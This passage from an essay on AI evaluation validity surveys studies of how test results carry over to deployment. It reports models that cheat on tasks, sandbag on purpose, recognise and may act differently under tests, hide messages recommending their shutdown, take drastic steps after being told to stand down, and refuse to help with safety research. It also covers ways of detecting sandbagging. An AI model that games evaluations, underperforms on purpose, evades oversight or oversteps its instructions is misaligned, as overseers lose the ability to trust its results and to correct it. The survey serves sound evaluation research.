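All three figures come from the same recorded runs, so a change in the model's capability can't explain the differences between them. But the model's propensity to cheat hid what it could have done honestly, so its failures under the usual rule are weak evidence that it couldn't do those tasks. METR regards none of the figures as a robust measurement, and relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. It also believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks affect how often models cheat. If so, how much cheating hides a model's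 capability would also change with the setting.

### Novices in a physical laboratory

Written tests usually leave out the people who will use a system, but Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) included them in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together model a workflow from virus research. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their safety classifiers, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from. Four people with AI models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks.

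The same generation of models had done very well on written and programming problems. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices such problems in biology, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, which multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16. On a test of practical virology knowledge, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without them, while experts scored 22.2%.

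If models had multiplied the odds of success by 4.16 in the laboratory too, about 17 of the 77 participants would have completed the core tasks. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, because far fewer people finished than expected. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, so it would probably have detected an effect as large as the one on paper.

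Some results suggested a smaller effect. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (P = 0.059). The group with models was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. After seeing the results, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

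Part of the gap between written tests and laboratory results seems to come from users masking the model's ability. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% and the assisted novices 25.3%. Novices may not know what to ask, or may reject a correct answer.

But masking by users can't fully explain the trial's results. Participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture. In another task, the models often gave wrong answers about which materials to use, so users sometimes failed because the advice was bad. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

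The trial, then, mostly tested a different system. A novice using a model in a laboratory needs skills that written questions don't test, though the written scores may still measure written knowledge accurately. Some developers now acknowledge this limit. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes its virology test as a measure of knowledge, not of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. The test also used only the 107 of 279 questions that don't require looking at images.

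The trial doesn't show how much today's models would help. Hong and colleagues warn against treating its result as a worst case, because models, interfaces and users' skills have all been changing.

### Recognising a test

The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* tested how well models recognise a test, whether or not they act on it. The researchers summarised tasks from records of their institute's everyday work with Claude Code, a coding agent. They then ran the same tasks in a simulated environment, where another model played the user and produced the tools' responses. They showed models one real record and one simulated record and asked which was the test. Most models did worse than guessing. The best, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

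The models did much better when the simulated task gave them an opportunity to sabotage safety research. They often explained that the situation was unusually sensitive, which suggests that they recognized the test from the task even though the environment was fairly convincing. Models also raised the possibility of a test without being asked. The preview of Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. The models often then carried on with the task and later reasoned as if the situation were real.

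The researchers found no sabotage. An automated judge flagged a few cases, but every flagged case that people reviewed was a false alarm. This is good evidence about how the models behave in such tests. It can't show that recognizing the tests had no effect on their behavior, because a model that behaved well only when it suspected a test would have produced the same result.

Refusals to help with safety research did carry over from the tests to real use. Sonnet 4.5 and the preview of Opus 4.5 often refused in the tests, and Sonnet 4.5 also refused twice when the researchers wanted help with their actual work. These two cases suggest that the refusals were not an artefact of the simulation, though they are too few to establish a rate.

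### Acting on the recognition

To find out whether recognising a test affects a model's behaviour, an evaluator can make the test more realistic and see what changes. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, using automated audits in which one model invents a scenario to probe another. In their main technique, the auditing model drafts several versions of each message, and a copy of the tested model criticises the drafts and picks the one that looks most like real use.

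To measure realism, a copy of the tested model compared an audit with a record of real use and judged which was more realistic. If it couldn't distinguish them, it would choose the audit about half the time. The technique raised the rate at which it chose the audit from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 14% to 23% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The rate rose from 2% to only 7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 1% to only 6% for GPT-5.5. Placing the tested model inside a real coding harness also helped, and combining the techniques helped more.

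These shares are far below half, whereas the UK institute's simulations of ordinary work were almost indistinguishable from real work. The studies tested different models, but they also made different comparisons. The institute matched each simulation to real tasks, while Ahlqvist and colleagues compared audits designed to provoke misconduct with ordinary conversations, so the subject matter could reveal which were audits.

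As the audits became more realistic, concerning behaviour increased in three of the models and decreased in GPT-5.5. The technique also made blunt requests subtler and built up pressure more gradually, so the increase does not show that the three models had behaved better earlier because they suspected a test. Sonnet 4.6 had refused blunt harmful requests but more often went along with harm hidden in routine work. Much of GPT-5.5's earlier misconduct had consisted of drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, after it discovered wrongdoing, was ordered to stand down and had nobody to contact. The more realistic audits no longer produced that situation.

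So the change in behaviour came at least partly from a change in the tasks, and the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of recognising a test. It shows how a propensity varies with the request, but it can't establish that any capability was unstable or masked. Ahlqvist and colleagues treat the rate of unprompted remarks about testing as a lower bound on how often models recognise a test, and models' success at telling audits from real use as probably closer to an upper bound. Neither figure limits how much recognising a test changes behaviour.

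### Doing badly on purpose

A model can sandbag without recognising that it is being tested if someone tells it to do badly. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers measured models' scores on a general knowledge test and then instructed the models to hit lower target scores. Models that were better at following instructions and reasoning were more susceptible to this kind of sandbagging, so these useful skills can also help a model hide what it knows.

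A model may also intend to underperform but fail to do so. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that models working on programming tasks sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they would sandbag, then produced correct code. It suggests that this intention is harder to turn into a plausible failure because code has to run. An evaluator who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model's capability was masked, even though the score was accurate.

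*Propensities Please* (2026) describes a design that separates these possibilities. The model receives the goal of helping as many users as possible and a warning that a high score on a dangerous-capability test would lead developers to modify it. It then attempts the same harmless tasks with and without a note saying that they belong to a dangerous-capability test. A lower score with the note would be evidence that the model was holding back. Because the warning explicitly tells the model to underperform, the result would not show that it would do so without the warning.

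An evaluator who has only a model's answers could detect deliberate underperformance if the score fell well below chance. On 200 questions with four options each, a model that knew nothing would get about 50 right by guessing. A model that got only 20 right would almost certainly have known many of the answers and avoided them. Psychologists use the same principle to detect people who feign memory loss. But *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small models told to underperform favoured certain positions in the list of options rather than avoiding the correct answers. According to *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), one small model, Llama-3-8B, gave option E 31.8% of the time and option F 26.1%. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the options, this habit produces a score near chance, as ignorance would, though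 the evaluator could still notice that the answers cluster.

Sandbagging is a clear case of masking. If the score recovers when the evaluator removes the instruction or incentive to underperform, the diagnosis is secure. Diagnosis is harder when someone has built the mask into the model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) simulates this problem. One team trains five models, some to underperform under certain conditions and others as decoys, and a second team must identify which models are sandbagging and on which tasks.

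### Surroundings that change behaviour

Most of these studies change one or two things at a time. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) varied 12 features of the environment independently, across 11 simulated workplaces and 23 models, and collected more than 600,000 samples. They measured unsanctioned behaviour, meaning actions a model takes on its own that people would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommends shutting the model down.

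Six of the features were strategic, in that they could affect whether misbehaviour would serve some goal of the model's. They included a threat to replace the model and a conflict between its goal and those of the people around it. The other six, such as the date or the amount of irrelevant material, had no such connection. The researchers fitted a model of the form

odds of unsanctioned behaviour = exp(*b* + *c*₁(*F*₁) + … + *c*₁₂(*F*₁₂))

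where *b* is a baseline for a particular AI model in a particular workplace, *F*₁ to *F*₁₂ are the features, and each *c* is the effect of one feature.

Strategic and non-strategic features explained the behaviour about equally well. The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a conflict of goals, telling it not to do things people would disapprove of, and telling it how independently to act. More capable models seemed more sensitive to conflicts of goals, although individual models varied a lot. The researchers found no trend in the importance of strategic features overall.

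A test that fixes all 12 features gives a rate for only that combination. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of test cases, and that two features absent from the test each double the odds. If deployment has both features, the rate there is about 7.5%. With a baseline of 10%, the same two features would raise the rate to about 31%. The effects alone can't give a rate for a new workplace, because the baseline may differ there. Multiplying the effects is also valid only if the formula is right, which an evaluator would have to check with new combinations.

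Another reason to distrust the absolute rates is that Järviniemi and colleagues' first tests produced almost no unsanctioned behaviour, so they changed the tests until it appeared. If researchers make such changes with a threat always present, misbehaviour may fall when they remove the threat only because they chose the version that produced the most misbehaviour with the threat present. To limit this problem, the team tested its changes on randomly chosen combinations of features and randomly chosen models.

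The study shows that a propensity can vary a great deal between settings while its response to a given feature stays fairly regular. On the dispositional view, evaluators should measure that pattern of response. The study concerns propensities, so it gives no evidence that any capability is unstable.

### Longer runs

How long a model runs can affect its behaviour even if nothing else changes. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to work on its own for very long periods. In limited internal use, staff saw unwanted behaviour that the existing tests had not captured. The company paused access, built new tests based on this behaviour, changed the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

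A longer run could have this effect just because it gives rare events more time to happen. Suppose a system has a 0.1% chance of doing something unwanted in any hour of work. It has a 61% chance of getting through 500 one-hour tests without doing so, and about a 10% chance of doing so at least once in a single 100-hour run. The hourly risk is the same in both cases, so an evaluator who knew it could calculate the risk of the longer run.

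That calculation fails if the hourly risk grows. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them to remember produced a model that stayed within its instructions for longer. Short tests could not have revealed the decline, because the capability itself depended on the length of the run. The model was also more persistent than earlier ones, which tended to stop when they met an obstacle. It often kept looking for a way around the obstacle, so it reached situations that the tests had never included.

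The account gives no failure rates for short and long runs, so we can't tell how much each cause contributed. It also compares a new model with older ones, so some of the change came from the model rather than the length of the run. An evaluator could separate these two effects by running the new and older models on the same tasks for an hour, a day and a week, and recording when each failure occurs.

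## Evidence that measured capabilities predict new tasks

Changing the software around a model or the length of its run can change its results. But if a test has measured a disposition, its result should at least predict how the model performs on other tasks when the software and run length stay the same. A correct prediction is stronger evidence when the new tasks differ more from those used for the measurement, and when a cruder method would not have predicted the results as well.

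Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried this on 15 language models in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, using a method called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). ADeLe builds on Bayesian triangulation, which Burden, Voudouris and colleagues used in 2023 to infer navigation and visual abilities from task performance. The earlier approach needed experts to model the abilities and rate the test items. In ADeLe, a language model rates the items, so the method can cover thousands of them from many benchmarks.

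### Rating what a task demands

ADeLe describes each test item with 18 ratings. Eleven cover cognitive demands such as attention, logical reasoning and working out what other people believe. Five cover knowledge of the natural, social, formal and applied sciences and of everyday life. The last two, atypicality and volume, cover features that make an item harder without demanding more ability. Atypicality is how unusual the item is, which matters because a model may have memorised a common one. Volume rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need. Ten easy additions in one question have more volume than a single addition but demand no more quantitative reasoning.

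A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance of getting the item wrong by guessing, so a question with four options scores 75%.

The ratings run from 0 to "5 or more", and a rubric describes each level and gives three examples. In one puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the reader must say where Sally will look for it. This puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

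GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample and settled on shared ratings. GPT-4o's agreement with these averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect. The ratings depend only on the items, not on which models failed them, so they avoid the circularity that Voudouris and colleagues criticised in item response theory.

GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models under test, and its own judgments of difficulty may have influenced the ratings. Its results were the easiest to predict, but probably not because of this influence, since they were also the easiest to predict for two methods that didn't use the ratings.

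### From results to a profile

To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, Zhou and colleagues take the items at each level of that demand and discard any that rate higher on another demand. For Llama-3.1-405B, this leaves 3,785 items. They plot the model's success rate at each level, fit an S-shaped curve, and define the model's ability as the level where the curve crosses 50%. Llama's ability in natural science is 4.3. They repeat this process for all 18 demands to produce the model's profile.

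The model got 62% of those 3,785 items right. If an evaluator added 500 copies of each of the 699 items at level 5, the model's average score would fall below 40%. Its ability would still be 4.3, because its success rate at each level wouldn't change.

Abilities above 5 are less trustworthy. The battery has few very hard items, and the best models still solve a fair share of them, so their curves may not fall to 50% within the range of the data. The fitting procedure also adds an artificial failure at level 20 for every model and gives it half of the total weight. An ability above 5 therefore depends partly on where Zhou and colleagues put that point.

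Ability profiles can explain results that seem to conflict. *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), Cambridge Judge Business School's announcement of the work's publication in Nature, attributes the dispute over whether AI can reason to tests that demand very different levels of the same abilities. A model with a logical reasoning ability of 3 would pass most items at level 2 and fail most at level 4, so two teams could test it competently and reach opposite conclusions.

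### How well the ratings predict

The simplest way to predict success on a new item is to compare its demands with the model's profile. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail an item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low. For their main predictions, Zhou and colleagues instead train a separate random forest, a program that combines many decision trees, on each model's results to predict success from an item's 19 numbers. The forest doesn't use the profile, so its accuracy is evidence that performance depends on the rated demands in a regular way, but only indirect evidence that the model has 18 distinct abilities. Zhou and colleagues also report that six of the dimensions predict almost as well as all 19.

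They measure accuracy with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

For comparison, suppose someone predicts the coding agent's results knowing only which tasks are short. Short tasks make up 90% of its successes (72 of 80) and 40% of its failures (8 of 20). If one success and one failure are picked at random, the success is short and the failure is long 54% of the time (0.9 × 0.6). Both are short or both are long 42% of the time (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6). AUROC counts these ties as half, so it is 0.54 + 0.42/2 = 0.75.

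Zhou and colleagues compared ADeLe with two predictors that work from the text of the question: a random forest that uses averaged standard word embeddings, and a small Llama model fine-tuned to predict success. They tested all three on random items, then on whole tasks and benchmarks not seen in training. The table gives averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

| Left out of training | ADeLe ratings | Word codes | Fine-tuned Llama |
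|---|---|---|---|
| Random items | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Whole tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

On random items, the fine-tuned model predicted success as well as the ratings did. The ratings were better only when the new items came from a different benchmark. The forest based on word codes did worse than guessing on new benchmarks, with an AUROC of 0.40 for GPT-4o. It had learned which words went with success in its training benchmarks, and those associations did not hold on the new ones. The ratings also lost accuracy on an unfamiliar benchmark, but they still ranked successes above failures about as well as the length label does for the coding agent.

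The ratings also gave better probabilities. Among items with similar predictions on new benchmarks, the average gap between predicted and actual success rates was about 4 percentage points for ADeLe and 12 for the fine-tuned model. Errors in opposite directions can cancel, so a small gap doesn't mean that each prediction is accurate. For example, if a predictor gives every item in a group a 60% chance, and the model always solves half of them and solves the others 20% of the time, the gap is zero.

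ADeLe's advantage nearly disappears for some models that reason at length before answering. On new benchmarks, its AUROC for OpenAI's o1 was 0.710, against 0.704 for the fine-tuned predictor. Its lead ranged from 0.006 to 0.044 across the six reasoning models in the study, compared with 0.086 for GPT-4o and 0.106 for Llama-3.1-405B. Leading models now usually reason in this way, so the overall average may overstate ADeLe's advantage for them.

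Zhou and colleagues think predictive accuracy falls on new benchmarks mainly because 20 benchmarks don't cover enough combinations of demands, and because the strongest models face too few hard items. They expect better coverage to bring accuracy close to its level on random items. That is plausible, but benchmarks also differ in ways the scales don't rate, and these hidden variables could cause the same fall. Adding benchmarks would help distinguish the two explanations. If accuracy stayed low on new benchmarks whose combinations of demands were already well covered, something outside the 19 numbers would be affecting performance.

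### Tendencies with an ideal range

More ability never hurts in ADeLe's curves, but a propensity can be too strong as well as too weak. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* gives each item an ideal band, a range of the propensity within which the model is likely to succeed:

P(success | *θ*) = *A* × σ(*a*(*θ* − *l*)) × σ(*a*(*u* − *θ*))

Here *θ* is the strength of the model's propensity, *l* and *u* are the lower and upper limits of the band, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)) is an S-shaped curve. The number *a* sets how sharply success falls off at the limits, and *A* scales the formula so that success is certain in the middle of the band. With no upper limit, the formula reduces to the rising curve used for a capability.

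One item offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average, at $15, but a very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500. On a scale where higher numbers mean more caution, the item's band runs from −3 to 1. With the study's standard settings, a model at −1 is certain to choose correctly, one at 1 has about a 54% chance, and one at 2 has about a 17% chance.

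The researchers measured four propensities in twelve models: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, introversion, and answering questions beyond their knowledge. Ten came from six families, and the others were GPT-4o and o1. GPT-4.1 rated the bands. The researchers used easy questions, so that failures would reflect propensity more than inability, and instructed the models to show each propensity at seven strengths.

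The measured propensity usually followed the instructions closely, with correlations above 0.9, though there were exceptions, such as 0.12 for one Nemotron model on introversion. The close match is good evidence that the method detects real changes in behaviour. It also means that a line of instructions can change these propensities a lot, so they are properties of the model together with its instructions.

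To test whether propensities help predict success on other tasks, the researchers added ratings of the ideal bands to the 18 ADeLe ratings. On 360 questions, half of which the supplied text didn't answer, the extra ratings usually raised the AUROC by about 0.02. On six existing benchmarks not designed to test propensities, the gain was 0.0015 for random items, which could easily be chance (p = 0.38), and 0.019 when the forest predicted results on a benchmark it had not seen (p = 0.0068). The gain of 0.019 means that, when one success is paired with one failure, the forest ranks the success higher in about two more of every hundred pairs.

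That p-value assumes that the results for the twelve models are independent, but the models come from only four families and answered the same questions, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. The test also does not directly support the study's claim that propensities measured on one benchmark predict behaviour on other tasks. As the study describes them, the forests receive the bands of each item and not the strength of the propensity measured earlier, so the results show only that it helps to know which tendencies an item rewards. A direct test would measure a model's caution on one set of questions and use that number to predict its choices on another.

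### Capabilities or model size

Larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so an apparent capability in a table of scores may just reflect model size. Kearns (2025) examined this in a master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, using 4,395 open models and 19 sets of multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and reasoning problems.

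Social scientists usually analyse such tables with a latent factor model:

*B* = *LF* + *E*

*B* is the table of scores, *F* contains each AI model's hidden capabilities, *L* gives the weight of each capability in each question set, and *E* is error specific to each set. Observational scaling laws, a method from computer science, extract the main patterns in the scores without allowing for this error, so a quirk in one set's format can be mistaken for a capability. Kearns's "structured capabilities model" includes the error term and lets capabilities depend partly on the logarithm of each AI model's size.

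In the ordinary factor model, a single factor accounted for 72% of the variation shared across the sets of questions, and it was partly a proxy for size. In Kearns's model, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. Kearns presents this more even split as a benefit of combining the two approaches, but including size seems to have contributed little. A version that left size out and only put the scores on a scale like log-odds gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%.

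Kearns then withheld one set of questions at a time and estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18. Kearns used the lowest 80% of scores on the withheld set to estimate how much performance on that set depended on each capability, then predicted the top 20%. So the test extends a pattern from weaker models to stronger ones, and wouldn't work for a task that no model had tried.

The average squared error was 3.56 for predictions from model size alone, 1.47 for observational scaling laws and 1.16 for the structured model. Both methods that estimate capabilities cut the error by more than half, so a model's results on some problems help predict its results on others beyond what its size can predict.

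The evidence that the structured model beats observational scaling laws is much weaker. The structured model did better on 12 of the 19 sets, but about 70% of its average advantage came from a single set of puzzles about the order of events. Without that set, its error is about 0.89, compared with 0.99 for observational scaling laws. Kearns reports that the overall difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.64). Some sets are hard for both methods, so it is fairer to compare them set by set, which gives a p-value of about 0.18.

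### New tasks in the same setting

These studies provide evidence that performance is stable *across tasks*. It is stable in this sense if a system succeeds equally often on old and new tasks with the same measured features, all within the test:

P(*Y* | *x*, old tasks, test) = P(*Y* | *x*, new tasks, test)

Someone who wants to predict deployment also needs the independence assumption, which says that performance is stable *across settings*.

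Performance can be stable across benchmarks but not between the test and the company, or the reverse. The coding agent's curve for success against number of steps might perfectly predict its results on five new benchmarks, but if the company's software discards the agent's reasoning after each command, the curve could still be too high for every repair there. Conversely, an agent that knows only one programming language might repair code in that language equally well in the test and at the company, but fail on a benchmark in any other language.

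The ADeLe forests couldn't have learned how the setting affects performance, because their inputs describe only the questions. Holding out a whole benchmark changes more than the tasks, such as the question style and answer format, and the forests' accuracy already falls noticeably. Deployment can also change the tools, the users and the length of the work. Zhou and colleagues regard better prediction on benchmarks as a prerequisite for assessing AI in realistic, interactive use, and acknowledge that their battery contains little that resembles an agent's work.

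To find out whether performance is stable across settings, evaluators have to compare predictions with records of actual use, as Williams and colleagues did for GPT-5.4's misbehaviour. To test ADeLe this way, evaluators would rate the demands of requests that a company had already given its system, use the system's benchmark results to predict which ones it completed, and check the predictions against the company's records. Zhou and colleagues made no such comparison, and neither did Kearns or the propensity study.

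A forecast that failed this test might still be useful. If deployment halved the odds of success on every task, all the predicted rates would be too high, but the tasks would stay in the same order of difficulty. The company could give the agent the repairs it was most likely to complete, and correct the predicted rates using a small sample of its own results. If deployment changed which tasks were hard, the company would need new ratings that included whatever the old ones had missed.

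## What must hold for a result to extend to deployment

A company that has not yet used the coding agent has no results of its own to correct a forecast. It has the test results, some knowledge of its own tasks and many reasons to worry that the tests don't match those tasks. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that writing about how far studies generalise mostly covers such worries, which they call threats, and rarely the assumptions under which a result would carry over. Researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private" because listing threats looks prudent, while stating an assumption invites criticism.

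### Drawing the differences

Pearl and Bareinboim make the assumptions explicit in diagrams. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first may directly affect the second. A square marked S has an arrow to every variable whose causes may work differently, or be differently distributed, in the study and the target. Leaving out an arrow from S to a variable assumes no such difference for that variable. If S had an arrow to every variable, the study and the target might have nothing in common, and no result could carry over. Pearl and Bareinboim developed this method to apply findings about the effects of treatments, such as drugs, from a study to a target. Here, the treatment is giving the agent a task.

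The simplest diagram for the coding agent has an arrow from task length to success, because long tasks are harder, and an arrow from S to task length, because the company has more long tasks. There is no arrow from S to success, which represents the independence assumption. Under this diagram, the reweighting that lowered the forecast from 80% to 55% is valid.

Contradictory instructions can be added to the diagram with an arrow to success and an arrow from S, because they occur in half of the company's long tasks and in none of the test's. If nobody recorded them, the setting can affect success through them, and the company can't block that path by comparing tasks of the same length. Success rates of 55% and 44.5% both fit the diagram, the test results and the company's mix of tasks. Pearl and Bareinboim call a quantity transportable only if every model that fits the diagram and the data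 gives the same answer, so the company's success rate isn't transportable. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a graphical criterion for deciding whether a quantity is transportable in any such diagram.

We can't tell from the data alone which diagram is right. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine a trial in Los Angeles that records people's language skills but not their age. Age changes how people respond to the treatment, and language skills matter only as a sign of age. Suppose New Yorkers have different language skills. The Los Angeles result applies to them unchanged if the only reason is that they learn languages at a younger age, but it may not if they are older.

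The company could face the same puzzle if the evaluator had recorded only the length of each task's written description. Someone would then have to find out why the company's descriptions are longer than those in the test. If its engineers are wordy and the repairs are no harder, the forecast should stay at 80%. If the repairs need more steps, and a long description means as many steps as it did in the test, the forecast should fall to 55%.

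Reweighting needs even more care when the agent itself affects the feature. Suppose the agent succeeds 95% of the time when it runs the code's automatic checks before finishing, and 35% of the time when it doesn't. It ran them on 75% of the test tasks, which gives the overall score of 80%. At the company, engineers run the checks on 90% of their own repairs, but the agent would run them on only 50% of its repairs because the checks are slow. The forecast should use the agent's 50%, which gives 65%, rather than the engineers' 90%, which would give 89%. Even the 65% forecast assumes that no hidden factor, such as an unusually messy codebase, makes the agent both less likely to run the checks and more likely to fail.

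### The extrapolator's circle

The company can leave out the arrow from S to success only if it knows that the agent works the same way on the company's code as on the test's. The obvious way to find out is to try the agent on the company's code, but then the company no longer needs a forecast. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle in his book *Across the Boundaries*. To justify extrapolating from one case to another, we seem to need to know the answer in the second case already.

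We could assume that two cases are alike until we have a reason to doubt it, as Rothwell suggested for medical trials. But Trott, in a review of Steel's book, points out that this rule gives the most freedom to extrapolate to people who know very little about either case, because they have the fewest reasons for doubt.

Steel's solution is to compare the two mechanisms only at the stages where important differences are likely. His main example is aflatoxins, poisons from mould that cause liver cancer in rats but not in mice. People who had eaten aflatoxins had more liver cancer, but many also had hepatitis B, which causes it too. Researchers could not ethically feed people aflatoxins, so they compared how rats, mice and humans process them. The first phase was similar in all three species, but in the second, only mice made the poison harmless very effectively. Researchers also found the same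 kind of DNA damage in exposed rats and in human cells in a dish. They concluded that rats were a better guide to humans than mice, without tracing the whole process in a living person.

The best stage to compare is a late one that every route to the outcome must pass through. If the cause still has its usual effect at that stage, earlier differences can't have mattered.

Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, doubts that this works for most predictions. People had already eaten aflatoxins and developed cancer, so researchers were looking for the cause of something they could observe. A government that wants to hand out mosquito nets for the first time has no outcomes to observe yet. People might hang the nets over their beds or use them for fishing, and existing data on the population would not show which. Khosrowi suggests testing parts of the mechanism separately, for example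 by checking whether the insecticide kills local mosquitoes, and asking people what they would do with a net. Their answers may be unreliable, but they are better than no evidence.

Khosrowi also explains why reweighting doesn't avoid the circle. It corrects for differences in how common a feature is, but not for differences in the feature's effect. Suppose documentation helped the agent in the test, but the company's documentation is out of date and misleads it. If the company has more documentation than the test did, reweighting will raise the forecast when the forecast should be lowered.

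### Comparing mechanisms in a neural network

The coding agent has an advantage over the rat because the company can run exactly the program that the evaluator tested. The agent also leaves a record of its work. To repair a fault, it might read the description, find the faulty file, edit it and run the checks. If the company expects its large old codebase to cause trouble mainly when the agent looks for the file, it could give the agent 50 faults that its engineers repaired last year and see how often the agent opens the right file. If the agent does so as often as in the test, the size of the codebase probably hasn't harmed the search.

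The agent could still edit the file badly. Checking a later stage would reveal more, but the last stage is the finished repair, and a company that checks finished repairs is testing the agent directly. So comparing stages saves effort only when an early stage is much easier to check than the finished repair.

The company can compare less of what happens inside the model. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that nobody can yet interpret the internal mechanisms of large neural networks in causal terms. Without a list of the stages by which a model arrives at a repair, the company can't know which stage to compare. The visible record may not help either if the concern is a propensity. A model that would misbehave only when nobody was watching could go through the same visible stages as a trustworthy one as long as it was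 watched.

### The same system and the same kinds of task

A forecast for the coding agent can extend to deployment only if the company deploys the system that the evaluator tested, with the same model, instructions, tools and scaffolding. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises treating any single study's findings as information about one specific configuration. The company can record the version of each part and compare the list with the evaluator's. But Lee and colleagues note that many companies rent a model from another firm, which may update it without telling them. The company can check for such changes by regularly rerunning a fixed set of tasks. With 100 tasks, it would notice if the agent's success rate collapsed, but it could easily miss a fall from 80% to 75%.

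The test must also include every kind of task that occurs in deployment, a condition called overlap. More precisely, every combination of relevant features in the target must also occur in the study, as Webster-Clark, Breskin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Transporting*. It does no harm if the test also includes tasks that the company never meets.

The company can check overlap by sorting its recent tasks by their features and counting how many test tasks match each combination. This becomes harder as the number of features grows, since ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations and the agent attempted only 100 tasks. Recording more features therefore reduces the chance of a hidden variable but makes it more likely that some combinations have no test task. Webster-Clark and colleagues faced this problem when they transported results from a breast cancer drug trial of 3,871 patients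 to 46,739 patients in a national registry. They adjusted for every variable that was associated with the outcome and recorded in both groups, and they warn that this approach makes missing combinations more likely.

A statistical model can fill the gaps only by adding assumptions. King and Zeng warn in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* that conclusions about cases far from the data may rest largely on "speculation hidden in convenient modeling assumptions". For example, the two curves that fitted the agent's results almost equally well put its success rate on 128-step repairs at 5% and 0.1%.

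The company could instead leave a gap in the test. Suppose a tenth of its tasks use a programming language the test didn't include, and the forecast success rate for the rest is 55%. The agent might fail all the tasks in that language or solve them all, so its overall success rate should be between 49.5% and 59.5%. That range may be narrow enough for the company to make a decision.

### Recorded features and hidden ones

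The evaluator must also have recorded the features that affect success and differ between the test and the company. Candidates can come from engineers who know the codebase or from a comparison like Reynolds's five-field audit. The evaluator can then vary each candidate while keeping the repair the same, for example by adding a contradictory instruction to half the tasks. If success doesn't change much, the company can ignore that feature. The evaluator can also use these tests to find support factors, such as clear descriptions.

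The people who judge the results may differ too. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) notes that human raters in a laboratory may not resemble those in deployment, and that some raters drop out. If people with weaker English are more likely to drop out and give different ratings, the remaining ratings are biased. The company could have its own engineers judge some of the evaluator's results to see whether they accept the same repairs.

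All these checks depend on someone suspecting the right feature. A sensitivity analysis instead calculates how much harm a hidden factor would have to do to change the decision. Suppose the company will use the agent only if it succeeds on at least half of the tasks. The forecast of 55% leaves a margin of 5 percentage points. Long tasks make up 70% of the work, so a drop of about 7 points in success on them would use up that margin. A factor that never occurred in the test and lowers success on long tasks by 30 points would cause such a drop if it affected 24% of the company's long tasks. If the factor made the agent fail every time, it would need to affect only 18% of them.

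An engineer could read 50 recent long tasks and judge whether any factor that harmful is that common. Contradictory instructions would be easy to notice because they occur in half of the tasks. But the analysis can't rule out such a factor, and several smaller ones could together eliminate the margin. It also treats the 55% as exact, although sampling error in a test of 100 tasks could eliminate the margin by itself.

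### Elicitation and signs of a test

The claim determines how hard evaluators should try to bring out a system's best performance. To forecast ordinary use, they should prompt the agent much as the company's engineers will. A score that specialists achieved after a week of adjusting prompts would be too optimistic.

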